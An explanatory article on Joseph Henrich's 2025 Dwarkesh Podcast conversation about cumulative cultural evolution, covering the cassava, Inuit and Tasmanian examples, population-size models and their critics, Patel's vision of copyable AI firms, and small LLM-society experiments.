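# Joseph Henrich on the Dwarkesh Podcast (2025): artificial intelligence and cumulative culture

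## The conversation and the theory of cultural evolution behind it

On 12 March 2025 the *Dwarkesh Podcast*, an interview show about artificial intelligence, science and history, released its host Dwarkesh Patel's nearly two-hour conversation with the anthropologist Joseph Henrich. Harvard University's *Joseph Henrich* (2025) lists the episode under its original title, "Why Humans Survived and Smarter Species Didn't". Henrich studies cultural evolution, which is change in what a population knows and does through variation, copying and selection of learned behaviour. He argues that humans owe their success much more to knowledge built up over generations than to the power of individual brains. Patel wanted to know what this implies for an AI society, a large population of AI systems that work together and exchange what they learn.

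AI takes up only about fifteen minutes of the episode, mainly from 32:00 to 40:26 and from 1:43:50 to about 1:50:30 in the published transcript, Patel's *Joseph Henrich — Humans defeated smarter species with cultural evolution*. Most of the rest concerns prehistory and medieval Europe, and the AI passages make little sense without that background.

Henrich trained as an aerospace engineer before he turned to anthropology. In a magazine profile, Holmes (2016) traces his interest in culture to fieldwork among the Matsigenka of the Peruvian Amazon. There he ran the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum of money and the other either accepts or leaves both with nothing. Westerners tend to reject anything much below half. No Matsigenka player rejected any offer, however small, which suggested to Henrich that people learn their sense of a fair split from those around them.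 According to his Harvard University biography, he spent almost ten years at the University of British Columbia, where he held professorships in economics and in psychology, and now holds a chair in human evolutionary biology at Harvard. His book *The Secret of Our Success* (2016) sets out his general theory. *The WEIRDest People in the World* (2020) applies it to Europe; the acronym stands for Western, Educated, Industrialized, Rich and Democratic.

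### Explorers who starved amid plenty

Henrich's best-known evidence comes from European explorers who died in places where other people lived well. In 1845 Sir John Franklin took two ships to look for the Northwest Passage, and the ice trapped them in the Canadian Arctic. Three years later the last of his men starved. As Holmes recounts, most of the crew were young and healthy, they carried the latest European equipment, and they had no children or old people to feed. The Inuit had lived there comfortably for generations and called a nearby bay Uqsuqtuuq, which means "lots of fat".

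A passage of Henrich's book that Scott Alexander quotes in Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2019) shows how much Franklin's men would have had to work out. To catch a seal, an Inuit hunter looks for a breathing hole with snow around it, because on bare ice the seal would hear him coming. He smells the hole to check that seals still use it, gauges its shape with a curved piece of caribou antler, and covers it again except for a small gap with a tuft of down on top. When the down moves, he thrusts his harpoon into the hole without seeing the seal. The harpoon has a detachable tip on a sinew line and a spike of polar bear bone, so he must also know how to kill a polar bear. To cook the seal, he needs a soapstone lamp, oil from blubber and a wick of one particular moss. For drinking water, he has to recognise old sea ice, which has lost most of its salt, by its colour and texture.

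Henrich's name for knowledge of this kind is cumulative culture: learned knowledge that builds up over generations until no individual could have invented it alone. Even people who grow up with it need years to absorb it. Henrich told Patel that male hunters are at their physical peak in their early twenties, yet the best hunters in a community are 36 to 40, and at 18 a hunter does not produce enough food to feed himself. (His book puts the peak of hunting success at around 30.)

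Patel objected that other animals seem far less clever than people, yet survive in the wild without any of this. Henrich answered with the example of camels that escaped from one of the lost expeditions, in Australia. Central Australia now has a large feral camel population. Camels can smell water a mile away, and their digestive systems break down toxins. On Henrich's account, humans have lost many such abilities because cooking and other inherited practices replaced them.

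Henrich uses the term "collective brain" for a population whose linked minds together produce and store such knowledge. Its power depends on its size, interconnection and diversity, and it can shrink. The Inuit spread from northern Alaska to Greenland at the expense of an earlier people, the Dorset, whose technology had probably declined by the time the Inuit arrived. In Henrich's account, the Dorset had dispersed, their languages had diverged, the groups had lost touch, and tools had begun to disappear. The Inuit had bows, sleds and boats, and social practices that kept their scattered groups in contact.

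The explorer cases are good evidence that fit, intelligent adults cannot work out a foraging life from scratch in a few seasons. They do not explain how the Inuit, who were no cleverer, developed one. In *The cultural niche*, Boyd, Richerson and Henrich (2011) called social learning (learning from others by imitation or teaching) the essential ingredient. But social learning alone does not explain where the knowledge first came from.

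### A recipe that nobody designed

Henrich's example is bitter cassava, also called manioc, a starchy root that grows well in poor soil and releases hydrogen cyanide when people eat it. The University of Notre Dame's *How should people approach traditions?* quotes passages from his book on how the Tukanoans of the Colombian Amazon make it safe. They scrape, grate and wash the roots to separate liquid, fibre and starch. They boil the liquid into a drink and leave the fibre and starch to sit for two more days before baking and eating them. Tukanoan women spend about a quarter of their day on this work.

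A cook would have great trouble discovering the purpose of the full procedure, because a much shorter one seems to work. Boiling alone removes the bitter taste and prevents the vomiting and diarrhoea of acute poisoning, but it leaves enough cyanide to cause goitre, nerve damage or paralysis of the legs after years of meals. Henrich imagines a Tukanoan mother who drops the tedious steps to see whether they matter. She notices nothing wrong, but decades later her family falls ill. Henrich calls such a practice "causally opaque", meaning that the people who carry it out cannot readily infer what each step does. According to BBC's *How do people learn to cook a poisonous plant safely?*, people asked why they do it will simply answer that it is their culture.

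Henrich told Patel that the procedure began with common sense, since raw bitter cassava tastes bad and people rinse it. Households then differ in how thoroughly they process it, sometimes for a reason and sometimes by mistake. A household that happens to process it more thoroughly takes in less cyanide, stays healthier and raises more children. Others notice that the family is doing well, without knowing why.

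The next step, copying, is the most important. People, including young children, prefer to learn from those who are healthy and successful, and they copy broadly because they cannot tell which habit produced the success. Henrich's book, as Slate Star Codex quotes it, gives the example of a basketball star whose form might come from off-season practice, his sleep schedule, his brand of shoe or a taste for carrots. An admirer who copies everything will pick up the useful habit along with the useless ones. In the cassava case, people copy the recipe along with a successful person's other habits. The more thorough version becomes the common one, further variations start from there, and after enough rounds the village has a procedure of many steps that removes a poison nobody has identified.

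Experiments give some support to the idea that people copy this faithfully. In a typical one, described in extracts that the University of Notre Dame reproduces, an adult takes a reward out of a puzzle box after a series of actions, some of them plainly irrelevant. Children and adults repeat the irrelevant actions, even when they are alone or the experimenter has told them not to. The tendency grows stronger with age if the box is puzzling enough.

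Patel doubted that the signal could be strong enough. Cyanide poisoning is dramatic, but Henrich's book makes the same argument for spices, which kill microbes in food. Patel found it hard to believe that anyone notices which neighbours are slightly healthier because of the spices they use. Henrich replied that the process resembles natural selection. Small differences in whom people attend to will add up, though a small benefit might take a thousand years to spread, while a large one takes decades. The later history of cassava fits that slow pace. The plant reached Africa in the seventeenth century without the Amazonian procedure, and the BBC reports that people there still take shortcuts and are occasionally poisoned.

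In *Blind imitation or a matter of taste?*, Mercier and Morin identify a weak point in the example. The laborious early steps remove bitterness and prevent immediate sickness, so any cook can see why they are useful. Only the final wait seems to be taken on faith. They wrote to Darna Dufour, whose cyanide measurements Henrich relies on, and asked whether the wait affects the taste. It does, because fermentation gives the bread a sourdough flavour and a texture that Tukanoans prefer, and people often remark on how well a particular woman bakes. Waiting also takes time but hardly any effort. Mercier and Morin concede that the preference could be a product of the custom, and they propose testing this by giving people from other cultures bread made with and without the wait.

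If they are right, cassava is a poor example of blind copying, because the cooks had reasons for every step. But those reasons had nothing to do with chronic poisoning, and Mercier and Morin accept that culture passes down techniques that one person would struggle to invent. Henrich's account of accumulation therefore largely survives this criticism, but his claim about faith in tradition needs better evidence. Alexander, who admires the book, has a more general reservation in Slate Star Codex. He thinks trial and error and imitation of the successful must be involved, but he is not sure they amount to a satisfying explanation. The cassava story is a plausible reconstruction of events that nobody observed.

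### The start-up problem and the pace of change

Only one surviving lineage depends on accumulated culture to this degree, even though it is so useful. Henrich attributes this to a start-up problem. Brain tissue uses a lot of energy, and an animal can use it either to solve problems by itself or to learn from others. Where little culture exists, the others know nothing worth learning, so selection favours brains that solve problems alone. But as long as animals don't learn from each other, culture never accumulates, and social learning remains less useful than solving problems alone.

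*The Cultural Brain Hypothesis* (Muthukrishna, Doebeli and colleagues, 2018), which Henrich co-wrote, presents a simulation based on this reasoning. It begins with 50 groups of ten individuals who have no useful knowledge and, in the main runs, no tendency to learn from one another. Each individual has a brain of size *b* and an amount of knowledge *a*, which can never exceed *b*. A larger brain lowers fitness and more knowledge raises it, so a large brain is an advantage only if the individual can acquire enough knowledge to use it. Individuals learn from a parent or by trial and error, may learn again later from more knowledgeable members of the parental generation, and sometimes move between groups. Whether they survive depends on *a* and *b*. The survivors reproduce, and brain size and the tendency to learn from others evolve.

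Heavy reliance on social learning requires access to a range of people who know different amounts. It also requires high copying fidelity, meaning that knowledge passes between learners with little loss relative to what individuals could find out for themselves. Under a narrow set of conditions, accumulated knowledge then favours brains that are better at social learning, and those brains accumulate more knowledge. If a species that has come to depend on culture loses fidelity or access to knowledgeable individuals, it comes under pressure towards smaller brains.

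Henrich suggested to Patel that human ancestors got across through a combination of circumstances two to three million years ago. They were already big-brained primates, with hands that could use tools. They also lived on the ground in a savanna full of predators, which pushes mammals into larger groups, where somebody is more likely to be doing something worth copying. Asked how large, he guessed a few hundred individuals but said nobody is really sure. The simulation shows that a take-off is possible, but it does not test Henrich's hypothesis about what set it off, because group size in the simulation results from the learning process itself and predators play no role.

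The remaining circumstance was the climate, which had begun to fluctuate more often. This matters because of a rule that comes out of models in which genes, individual learning and cultural learning compete:

| Pace of environmental change | What selection favours | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Slow | Genes | The right response stays the same long enough to become instinct |
| Moderate | Culture | Genes lag behind, but what the parents know still holds |
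| Fast | Individual learning | The parents' knowledge is out of date |

In a hypothetical example, if a berry stays poisonous for a hundred thousand years, an inborn disgust for it takes less effort than teaching every child to avoid it. If the safe berries change every few dozen generations, instinct evolves too slowly, but a grandmother's advice is still good. If they change several times in one life, her advice may be deadly, and the young do better to test for themselves. Henrich gave no figures for the rates of change that separate these cases.

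Patel pointed out that in San Francisco people in their twenties, with little accumulated know-how, build important products. Henrich answered that as cultural change speeds up, older people's knowledge loses value, and learners should look to people closer to their own age. He thought social learning still steers young people. Patent records show that people are nine times more likely to patent in a given narrow field, such as synthetic adhesives, if their parent of the same sex did so.

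### The Church and Europe's collective brain

In his second book, Henrich uses the collective brain to explain why the Industrial Revolution began in Europe. The medieval Catholic Church banned polygyny and marriage between cousins, at one point up to sixth cousins, and encouraged inheritance by will in place of joint ownership by brothers and uncles. Over centuries, he argues, this broke up clans into small monogamous families. People who could no longer count on their kin moved around, joined guilds, monasteries, towns and universities, and learned to trust strangers, so ideas spread between people whom clans had kept apart. Henrich has found little evidence that the Church intended any of this, which is why he had cited it earlier, when discussing AI, as an innovation he was not sure an AI would have thought of.

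In support, he cites a database of bishoprics. Regions that spent longer under the Church produced more patents between 1980 and 2014, even when compared only with others in the same country. Historians dispute the thesis, and Henrich told Patel that some prefer explanations specific to Europe, such as its royal families or its coal. Rather than argue with them over Latin texts, he looks for the same pattern elsewhere. His group has used language-model techniques to score thousands of Chinese books for traits such as individualism, and he reports that these scores vary with the strength of kinship ties, as they do in Europe. This supports a general link between kinship and psychology, but it has less bearing on whether the Church set Europe on its course, which is the point historians contest.

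## Patel's case that AI societies will learn faster than human ones

Henrich attributes both the spread of the Inuit and the rise of industrial Europe to how many minds a society connects and how freely ideas pass between them. Patel asked what would happen if those minds were artificial. He meant future systems that can do anything a person can do on a computer, not the models of early 2025. He suspected that their advantage over humans in social learning might be as large as the one humans have over other primates, and that the world would change abruptly as a result.

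### What AIs could share

People pass on knowledge slowly because an expert has to put what she knows into words and actions, and each new learner starts from almost nothing. Patel argued that nobody would have to teach an AI this way, because its owner could copy it along with everything it had learned. AIs could also send each other their internal states instead of words, and their population could grow without biological limits. One AI could acquire the equivalent of a doctorate in every field, with the cost shared among all its copies. He said that if such systems held the whole internet in view at once, humans would look to them like "those people isolated in Tasmania".

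Patel had made the case at greater length in a January 2025 essay, *What fully automated firms will look like*, which he developed with the AI researchers Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu. He imagines a company whose workers and managers are all AIs. Google could run a million copies of its best engineers, with their judgement and unwritten know-how intact. Copies of a single AI chief executive could replace Google's 30,000 middle managers, review every change to the code and answer every customer. A central version would send out specialised copies and later absorb what each had learned. It might do this through written summaries, direct changes to its weights (the numbers that store what a model has learned), or "latent representations", the numerical form in which a neural network does its internal work. Patel expects almost no miscommunication between copies. In a footnote, though, he considers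 whether they should still communicate in something like words, because having to compress a thought forces the sender to pick out what matters.

The most profound difference Patel sees between AI firms and human ones is that AI firms could evolve. He takes up the writer Gwern Branwen's question of why outstanding companies do not clone themselves and take over every market. Branwen's answer is that companies consist of people, who cannot be copied. A company therefore cannot reproduce its culture elsewhere, and may lose its own culture over time. On the podcast, Patel gave the example of SpaceX. If its whole staff were AIs, someone could save the company as it was at its most effective, make a thousand copies and set each to work on a different hardware problem. If another team seemed to have a better culture, its owners could copy that one too. There would then be many variants to select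 from, and the good ones could be preserved exactly. Something outside the firm would still have to show which variants were good, and Patel expects profit and loss to keep doing so.

He labels the essay informal speculation and is 25% sure that it roughly describes how such firms will work. In support, he quotes a passage from *The WEIRDest People in the World* on how cumulative culture turns societies into "collective brains", and adds that thousands of years of data suggest population size is "the key input" for new ideas. In that passage, however, Henrich attributes differences in innovativeness largely to how fluidly information spreads among "engaged minds" and between generations, and does not mention population size.

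In response to Patel's argument, Henrich said that AI "holds great potential for expanding the collective brain". He found the idea of replicated firms interesting as a broad sketch. He said he had no strong opinions about any of this, but worried that exact copying and uniformity would make such a society less inventive.

### The Tasmanian model

Henrich worked out the effect of population size mathematically for the case of Tasmania. According to *Demography and Cultural Evolution* (Henrich 2004), people walked there from Australia about 34,000 years ago, and the rising sea cut them off between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago. When Europeans began to arrive in the eighteenth century, the Tasmanians had only about 24 kinds of tool. Aboriginal Australians across the strait had nearly all of these and hundreds more. At one Tasmanian site, archaeologists found three stone tools for every bone tool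 in layers 7,000 years old and fifteen in layers 4,000 years old. Bone tools disappear from the record about 3,500 years ago. Henrich believes that the Tasmanians also lost, or never developed, cold-weather clothing, barbed spears and fishing nets.

In his model, everyone in a new generation tries to copy the most skilled person in the previous one. Most fall short, typically by an amount α. But their results vary, with a spread of β, and through luck or experiment a few surpass the person they copied. The next generation copies the best of these. A larger group is more likely to include someone exceptionally good, so it has a better chance of making up for what is lost in copying.

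Henrich assumes that skill follows a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve with a long tail on the high side. In a population of *N* learners, the best person is then ahead of the average by β ln *N*, on average. Those who copy that person fall short by an average of α − βε, where ε is a mathematical constant of about 0.577. Subtracting the loss from the lead gives the result:

Change in average skill per generation = −α + β(ε + ln *N*)

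Skill improves only if *N* is greater than e^(α/β − ε). The threshold is higher for skills that are hard to copy, and Henrich uses this to explain why the Tasmanians gave up bone tools while their stone tools improved slightly. He starts with an estimate of 4,000 Tasmanians when Europeans arrived. He then leaves out children and assumes that men and women learned different skills, which gives 800 to 1,000 learners for any one skill.

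Suppose that for some difficult skill α is eight times β. The equation then gives these results:

| Number of learners | Change in average skill per generation |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | −0.5β |
| About 1,700 | 0 |
| 1 million | +6.4β |
| 1 billion | +13.3β |

A society of 1,000 slowly loses the skill, even though its members are as clever as anyone else and always copy their most skilled member. They may reinvent the better technique from time to time, but it will disappear again.

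### What the equation implies for AI societies

Neither Henrich nor Patel applies this equation to AI, but if it held there, the rate of improvement would grow with the logarithm of the number of learners. Each tenfold increase in learners adds 2.3β to the rate, and a thousandfold increase, from a million to a billion, only about doubles it. Speed has a much larger effect, because a society of any size that completes its rounds of copying in half the time improves twice as much per year. On this model, Patel's point about rapid transfer between AIs is therefore stronger than his point about their numbers.

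The logarithm depends on the assumption that results follow a Gumbel distribution, in which extremely good results are so rare that the best of a billion attempts is not very far ahead of the best of a million. Henrich got the same pattern from the logistic distribution, but its upper tail thins out in much the same way. If enormous breakthroughs were more common, large populations would bring larger returns. A different kind of model, in *Greater than the sum of its parts?* (2017), is also more favourable to large populations. In that model, separate populations combine each other's inventions, and small changes in population size have disproportionate effects on how many cultural traits a population has.

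The number of learners in the equation, *N*, may also be smaller than the number of AIs. If a thousand identical AIs make the same attempt and the same mistake, the best result among them is no better than any other, so *N* is effectively one. Henrich notes that with perfect replication α and β are both zero. Average skill then stays the same, because nothing is lost and no learner does better than the one it copied.

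A good reply for Patel would be that AIs might be able to reduce α and keep β. Human societies cannot easily do this, because in people both come from the same imperfect process of learning. The AIs' owners could copy the best performer exactly and then have the copies try different things, which would remove the loss and preserve the variation. With α at zero, the gain for a million learners rises from 6.4β to 14.4β. Patel does expect innovations to come from "lucky mistakes" and "deliberate experiments" as well as from inventions made from scratch. But the benefit would depend on how much the attempts differed, which the number of copies does not reliably indicate.

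### Do larger human groups do better?

Henrich's model matters little here unless population size has this effect among people. The best-known evidence that it does comes from Pacific islands, where it is easier to tell which groups were in contact than on a continent. In *Population size predicts technological complexity in Oceania* (2010), the anthropologists Michelle Kline and Robert Boyd compared the fishing and shellfish-gathering tools of ten island groups around the time of early European contact. They scored each tool by its number of working parts, so a stick for prying clams off a reef scored one and a baited crab trap scored sixteen. Larger populations, up to Hawaii's 275,000, had more kinds of tools and more complicated ones, though ten island groups is a small sample.

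*Bigger groups make better tools*, in Science News Explores, describes a 2013 experiment in which Maxime Derex and colleagues put 366 male students in groups of 2, 4, 8 or 16. Over 15 rounds, the students could make either a simple arrowhead or a fishing net, which was harder to make but earned more. All the groups had seen demonstrations of both. Small groups were much more likely to fall back on the arrowhead and lose the ability to make the net, much as Henrich's model predicts.

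*Group size and cultural complexity* (Andersson and Read, 2014) reanalysed the data and concluded that the larger groups had performed worse. A later experiment with paper planes, *Increasing population size can inhibit cumulative cultural evolution* (2019), also went against the prediction. The planes flew further over successive generations of participants when each person could learn from one predecessor, but not when they could learn from two or four. An exploratory analysis suggested that the additional planes had overloaded people's working memory, so they copied less selectively. If that is the reason, the result counts against Henrich more than against Patel, because the AIs Patel describes could hold far more than four examples at once.

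The broadest attack came from Vaesen, Collard and colleagues (2016), in *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity*. They object that Henrich's learners all copy the best performer, while fieldwork suggests that people in small-scale societies learn mainly from their parents. When they simulated learners who copied only a parent, or who did whatever most people did, the link between population size and skill vanished. They also dispute the Tasmanian record. Bone points, they argue, are the only artefact that the Tasmanians are known to have given up, and making one involved little more than breaking a long bone and grinding the end. The same people went on making woven baskets, waterproof shelters and bark canoes, all of which were harder to make. (Vaesen and colleagues call the canoes seaworthy; Henrich had called them crude.)

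They then counted the studies that had tested population size alongside at least one rival explanation. Only two of the eight supported an effect of population size, Kline and Boyd's and one of small-scale food producers. Four of the others found that complexity was associated only with environmental risk, such as the danger that a food source will fail. Mark Collard, the critique's second author, had himself found evidence that population size matters. In *Population Size and Cultural Evolution in Nonindustrial Food-Producing Societies*, Collard, Ruttle and colleagues (2013) studied 40 farming and herding groups and found that the larger ones had richer and more complex toolkits.

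Later in 2016, Henrich, Boyd and colleagues replied in *Understanding cumulative cultural evolution* that their critics had tested the wrong quantity. In the theory, *N* is the number of people who learn from one another, which may be much larger than a local census figure. One of the negative studies treated nine Shoshone groups in western North America as separate populations, although Shoshone groups intermarried, formed alliances and held rituals together. The census figures were also doubtful. For one Californian people, the source behind most of the negative results gives a population of 360, while another gives 3,900.

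Henrich's original paper had already covered copying from parents. If people copy the best performer only some of the time and their parents otherwise, skill changes more slowly, but the threshold stays the same. The link disappears only if nobody ever copies the best performer. Henrich and colleagues also cite experiments with knots, jigsaw puzzles and virtual totem poles in which larger groups did better, and research showing that larger cities are more innovative. They left the Tasmanian evidence for a separate paper.

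Their reply seriously weakens the negative studies, but it also makes the theory harder to test. If researchers cannot measure how many people learn from one another, its defenders can always attribute a failure to find the effect to unrecorded contact. The islands avoid much of this problem, and the prediction held there. It is reasonable to conclude that small numbers and isolation can hold back a society's technology. Patel's claim that population size is *the* key input goes further than this evidence, which comes from human groups far smaller than billions of AIs, such as 16 students or 275,000 Hawaiians.

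### The internet as a test case

Patel himself raised the internet as a difficult case for the theory. It linked far more minds than any earlier technology, and he said that someone thinking in terms of collective brains in the 1990s might have expected it to boost research and productivity as another round of urbanisation would. He could see no clear sign of this in the growth figures. Henrich agreed that the internet should have led to more innovation, but said he did not have a full answer and was not satisfied that anyone had found the best way to work it out.

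His partial answer is that meeting face to face is special in some way. He described research on air travel which found that a direct flight between two cities increases the flow of ideas between them, even in this century, when the internet already connects them. He suggested that people probably have to build trust before they share ideas, and that they need more of it when they are very different from each other. Some of this research finds that direct flights matter even more between culturally distant places, which probably also have more to offer each other.

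On this account, the internet increased the number of people who could learn from one another much more than the number who did. AIs might not face the same obstacle. Patel's automated firm consists largely of copies that work towards the same goal, so they would have little reason to withhold anything from each other. But they would also have less to learn from each other than from AIs that different companies had trained on different data. Those AIs would have different owners, who might have good reasons not to let them share what they knew.

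## Henrich's reservations: error, chance meetings, shocks and human purposes

Most of Henrich's reservations concern where a society of identical AIs would get new ideas if its members have little to teach one another. Human societies get much of their novelty from accidents, and he wondered what would replace those accidents in a society that copies exactly and meets few surprises. He raised these points as worries, not as proof that AI societies must stagnate.

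### Copying mistakes and hallucinations

Henrich said that a huge number of innovations began when somebody copied something wrongly and the result turned out better. Such mistakes produce variants that nobody would have risked on purpose because, as he had explained earlier in the conversation, changing a good tool almost always makes it worse. Hadza hunters in Tanzania, for example, knew from use how their bows behaved, but they could not tell researchers what a different wood would do because they had never tried one.

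Patel found this funny because people had until recently complained that LLMs "hallucinate", or state falsehoods as facts. "At some level, hallucination is no different than creativity," he said. Henrich allowed that there might be a way to harness it.

Patel's comparison leaves out how useful errors are selected. In the cassava story, errors were useful because people imitated healthier families rather than sicker ones. An AI's useful mistakes also need to be separated from the rest. Programmers and mathematicians can do this well by running the program or checking the proof. With a business strategy or a new form of government, it may take years to find out whether a mistake was beneficial.

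### Meeting by chance and meeting everyone

Henrich also thought chance meetings were very important for innovation. He mentioned a study that tracked people's phones and found that Silicon Valley companies are more likely to cite each other's patents if their staff go to the same coffee shops. He did not name the study, but his description fits Atkin, Chen and Popov's *The Returns to Face-to-Face Interactions* (2022), which used phone location data from 2016 and 2017 to follow more than 51,000 people who worked at firms that apply for patents. According to UCLA Anderson Review's *The Role of Chance Encounters in Silicon Valley Innovation*, the economists counted a meeting whenever the phones of two people from different employers were in the same building for at least ten minutes of a half-hour.

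People arrange to meet those they want to learn from, so a simple link between meetings and citations would prove little. Atkin and colleagues therefore looked at people who worked next door to each pair of firms, in industries with no connection to each other. These neighbours had little reason to arrange a meeting, so how often they crossed paths depended mostly on where the roads, homes and cafés were. The economists used this to estimate how often workers at the two firms would meet by chance. They also left out meetings within five kilometres of either office. They concluded that losing a quarter of all face-to-face meetings would reduce citations between Silicon Valley firms by about 8%. They cannot tell whether two people in the same café ever spoke, and citations measure how far existing ideas travel rather than how many new ones appear.

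Patel answered that AIs can "meet with everybody at once". This is a good but limited reply. People depend on luck because they cannot meet everyone and do not know whom to meet, and an AI that could take in everybody's work would have neither problem. The Silicon Valley result also supports him, since it suggests that more contact spreads more knowledge.

But meeting everyone may reduce innovation. In a 2016 experiment by Maxime Derex and Robert Boyd, partly connected groups accumulated more innovations than fully connected ones. When people can all see each other's work, they tend to converge on whatever is ahead early on. Smaller groups that are out of touch for a while try different things, which they can combine later. *TerraLingua* (2026) reviews earlier work suggesting that groups of LLMs also innovate most when they are partly connected. The owners of an AI society could easily keep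 some of its members apart, but they would then give up, at least for a time, the complete sharing that Patel considers its great advantage.

### Shocks and copies that go out of date

Recessions, bad weather, wars and pandemics constantly hit human societies. Henrich said these shocks "inject new information into the system", and he worried about a system that was too homogeneous and had too little of this noise. He also wondered what AI developers would do when they ran out of training data.

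Patel did not respond to the point about shocks. He could have said that AIs doing paid work would be affected by the same recessions and wars as their customers. The AIs' uniformity seems the more serious problem, since identical copies would tend to react to a shock in the same way.

Henrich had a similar worry about Patel's plan to save SpaceX at its best and run a thousand copies. A firm's habits suit a particular time, and a fixed copy might no longer work ten years later, when everything around it had changed. As a remedy, he suggested keeping many different variants. This answers the objection in principle, but someone has to pay for variants that look inferior today, and a company with strong competitors will be tempted to run only its best one.

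Variety can survive copying, though. Henrich worries that the modern world is losing languages and ways of life, but he also pointed to Japan, which adopted many Western institutions and adapted them into something new. Japan's written law resembles American law, yet the Japanese tend to settle disputes by mediation where Americans would sue. Copies of an AI firm might diverge in the same way if their owners placed them in different environments and let them change.

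### Undesigned institutions and the choice of problems

Henrich thought the discussion had dwelt too much on technology, since some of the most important innovations in history were institutions that got people to cooperate. One was the belief in powerful gods who care about how people behave. Another was Europe's small monogamous family, which he was not sure an AI would have thought of. Cultural evolution produced it because societies that had it worked differently, and the effects became apparent over centuries.

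Patel replied that this might strengthen his case, since AI societies could try a wider range of cultures and copy the best ones more exactly. That is plausible where results come quickly. AIs might compare a thousand ways of running a design team within weeks, for example. But the Church's marriage rules took effect only as fast as people married, moved away and raised children. AIs trying to improve human institutions by trial and error would have to wait for people to respond to each change, or rely on simulations of them.

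Henrich's last reservation concerned human purposes rather than novelty. He said that people have the big advantage of "having stuff they care about", including things they want to invent, so at some point the AI is still a tool. Near the end, Patel said that if AI succeeded, human abilities would hardly matter because AIs would do everything. Henrich still expected people to work out which problems needed solving. He said people could tell the AIs to do that too, but the AIs "might not be that good at that. I don't know. We'll see."

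He was probably right to leave this open, because spotting a promising problem is a skill, and AIs may well acquire it. But even if they do, that does not determine whose wishes decide what counts as a solution. In Patel's own scheme, the automated firms succeed or fail by profit and loss, which depend on what customers want.

### Do language models have a culture?

Patel and Henrich were discussing future systems. Patel discussed existing ones in October 2025 with Andrej Karpathy, an early OpenAI researcher who later led Tesla's self-driving programme, in *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*. Patel suggested that LLMs automatically get the cultural loop that humans took tens of thousands of years to establish, because developers train new models on the same texts as old ones, and often on the old ones' output. Karpathy partly agreed, but said LLMs "don't really have culture right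 now" and thought this was one of the things holding them back. He could imagine an LLM editing a giant scratchpad as it works, writing a book for other LLMs, or setting another LLM harder and harder problems. He had seen no convincing example of any of these, and thought the models were still too much like "savant kids" to create a culture.

Researchers have tried both ideas on a small scale. The results are relevant to several of Henrich's points, although the researchers did not set out to test his reservations and used models much weaker than the best of 2026.

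*The Ratchet Effect in Silico* (Zhuang, 2025) describes POLIS, a system in which four small models from different developers learn from one another. A generator produces problems near the limit of the models' abilities, and each model tries to solve them alone. A solution is kept only if every other model accepts it. The models then rank the accepted solutions for qualities such as clarity, and the best go into a shared memory. Once 1,024 checked solutions have built up, the models train on them, and the cycle continues.

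On four tests of mathematical and scientific reasoning, the models' average scores rose by between 8.8 and 18.9 points. Zhuang then removed parts of the system one at a time. The four models averaged 54.8 with the full system. Without the peer check, they learned from their own unchecked mistakes and averaged 37.8, lower than the 41.5 they had averaged before any of this training. Hallucination was harmful in this experiment without a strict filter, though it may resemble creativity, as Patel said.

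POLIS also gives some support to Henrich's worry about uniformity. A mixed group improved faster and levelled off higher than groups of models of similar size. The weaker models gained most from the mixture, and the stronger ones did not get worse. Zhuang warns that training every model on the same solutions could gradually reduce this diversity. The test was narrow, with four models and problems that mostly have one right answer, and Zhuang did not vary which models could learn from which.

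The simulation in *TerraLingua* is closer to Karpathy's shared scratchpad. Each run starts with twenty LLM agents on a grid, where they look for food, send messages, can produce offspring and die after at most 100 steps. They can also write notes, which remain after their authors die and which other agents can read, edit or destroy. The researchers ran eight versions of this world five times each, for up to 3,000 steps, and had another LLM work out which notes built on earlier ones. Six of the versions gave these averages:

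| Version | Steps before the population died out or the run ended | Notes per agent |
|---|---|---|
| Standard: scarce food, minimal guidance | 1,671 | 5.3 |
| No guidance beyond the physical rules | 1,590 | 2.3 |
| Instructions to be creative | 108 | 9.6 |
| Longer memory | 755 | 2.8 |
| Plentiful food and longer memory | 419 | 3.7 |
| Agents cannot read notes | 2,251 | 3.3 |

In the standard version, the longest chain of notes that built on one another averaged 175 links. One line of notes began with first encounters and offers to collaborate, then led to a protocol for sharing energy and later a detailed master plan. When food was plentiful, the longest chain averaged 102 links, although a larger share of the notes was highly original.

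The comparison between the well-fed and standard populations is weak evidence that hardship helps a culture to accumulate, an idea Henrich's remarks about shocks might suggest. The well-fed agents also had longer memories, which shortened the life of populations even when food was scarce. The well-fed populations lasted only a quarter as long as the standard ones, so they had much less time to build long chains. Scarcity was also a permanent feature of the standard world, while Henrich was talking about sudden changes.

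The differences in guidance are more relevant to his point about human purposes. Agents told to be creative wrote a great deal, neglected food and reproduction, and soon died out. Agents given no guidance wrote less than half as much as the standard ones. A few words from the researchers about what to aim for therefore greatly changed what the agents did, though more capable systems might be better at setting their own goals.

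The populations that could not read notes at all lasted longest, and the researchers think this is because their agents had less to process. Access to the accumulated notes did not help these societies survive in the way that knowledge of seals and lamps helped the Inuit. The societies accumulated documents, but it is doubtful whether they had cumulative culture in Henrich's sense.

### AI as an aid to human groups

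Henrich said he was particularly interested in using AI to help groups of people solve problems. A modest example is his lab's work on Chinese books, which he uses to test his ideas about kinship. The researchers start with a modern English questionnaire that psychologists have validated, for example one measuring individualism. Software that compares texts by meaning finds passages in old Chinese books that match each item, and the researchers use these to build an equivalent questionnaire in ancient Chinese. They then score every paragraph by how closely it resembles the items. The material includes local gazetteers from late imperial China and about 7,000 books spanning 2,000 years, far more than a team could score by hand. People chose the question, and they still have to judge whether a resemblance in wording is evidence of the psychology of the time.

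Machines could also help in a different way, by discovering things that people then learn and pass on. Brinkmann, Eisenmann and colleagues (2025) tested this with 1,155 people in *Experimental Evidence for the Propagation and Preservation of Machine Discoveries in Human Populations*. Each player made ten moves through a network in which every link added or subtracted points. Taking the best immediate reward each time earned at most 2,000 points. A player who accepted three small losses could reach links worth 400 points each and earn up to 2,650, but people dislike losses and rarely try this.

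The researchers set up 30 populations, each with five generations of eight players. In half of them, three of the first eight players were machines that had learned the game by trial and error. Later players chose someone from the previous generation to learn from. They saw average scores but not which players were machines. In nine of the 15 populations with machines, human players used the machines' strategy in all four later generations. In the other six, the strategy died out. Only one player in the 15 human-only populations discovered it.

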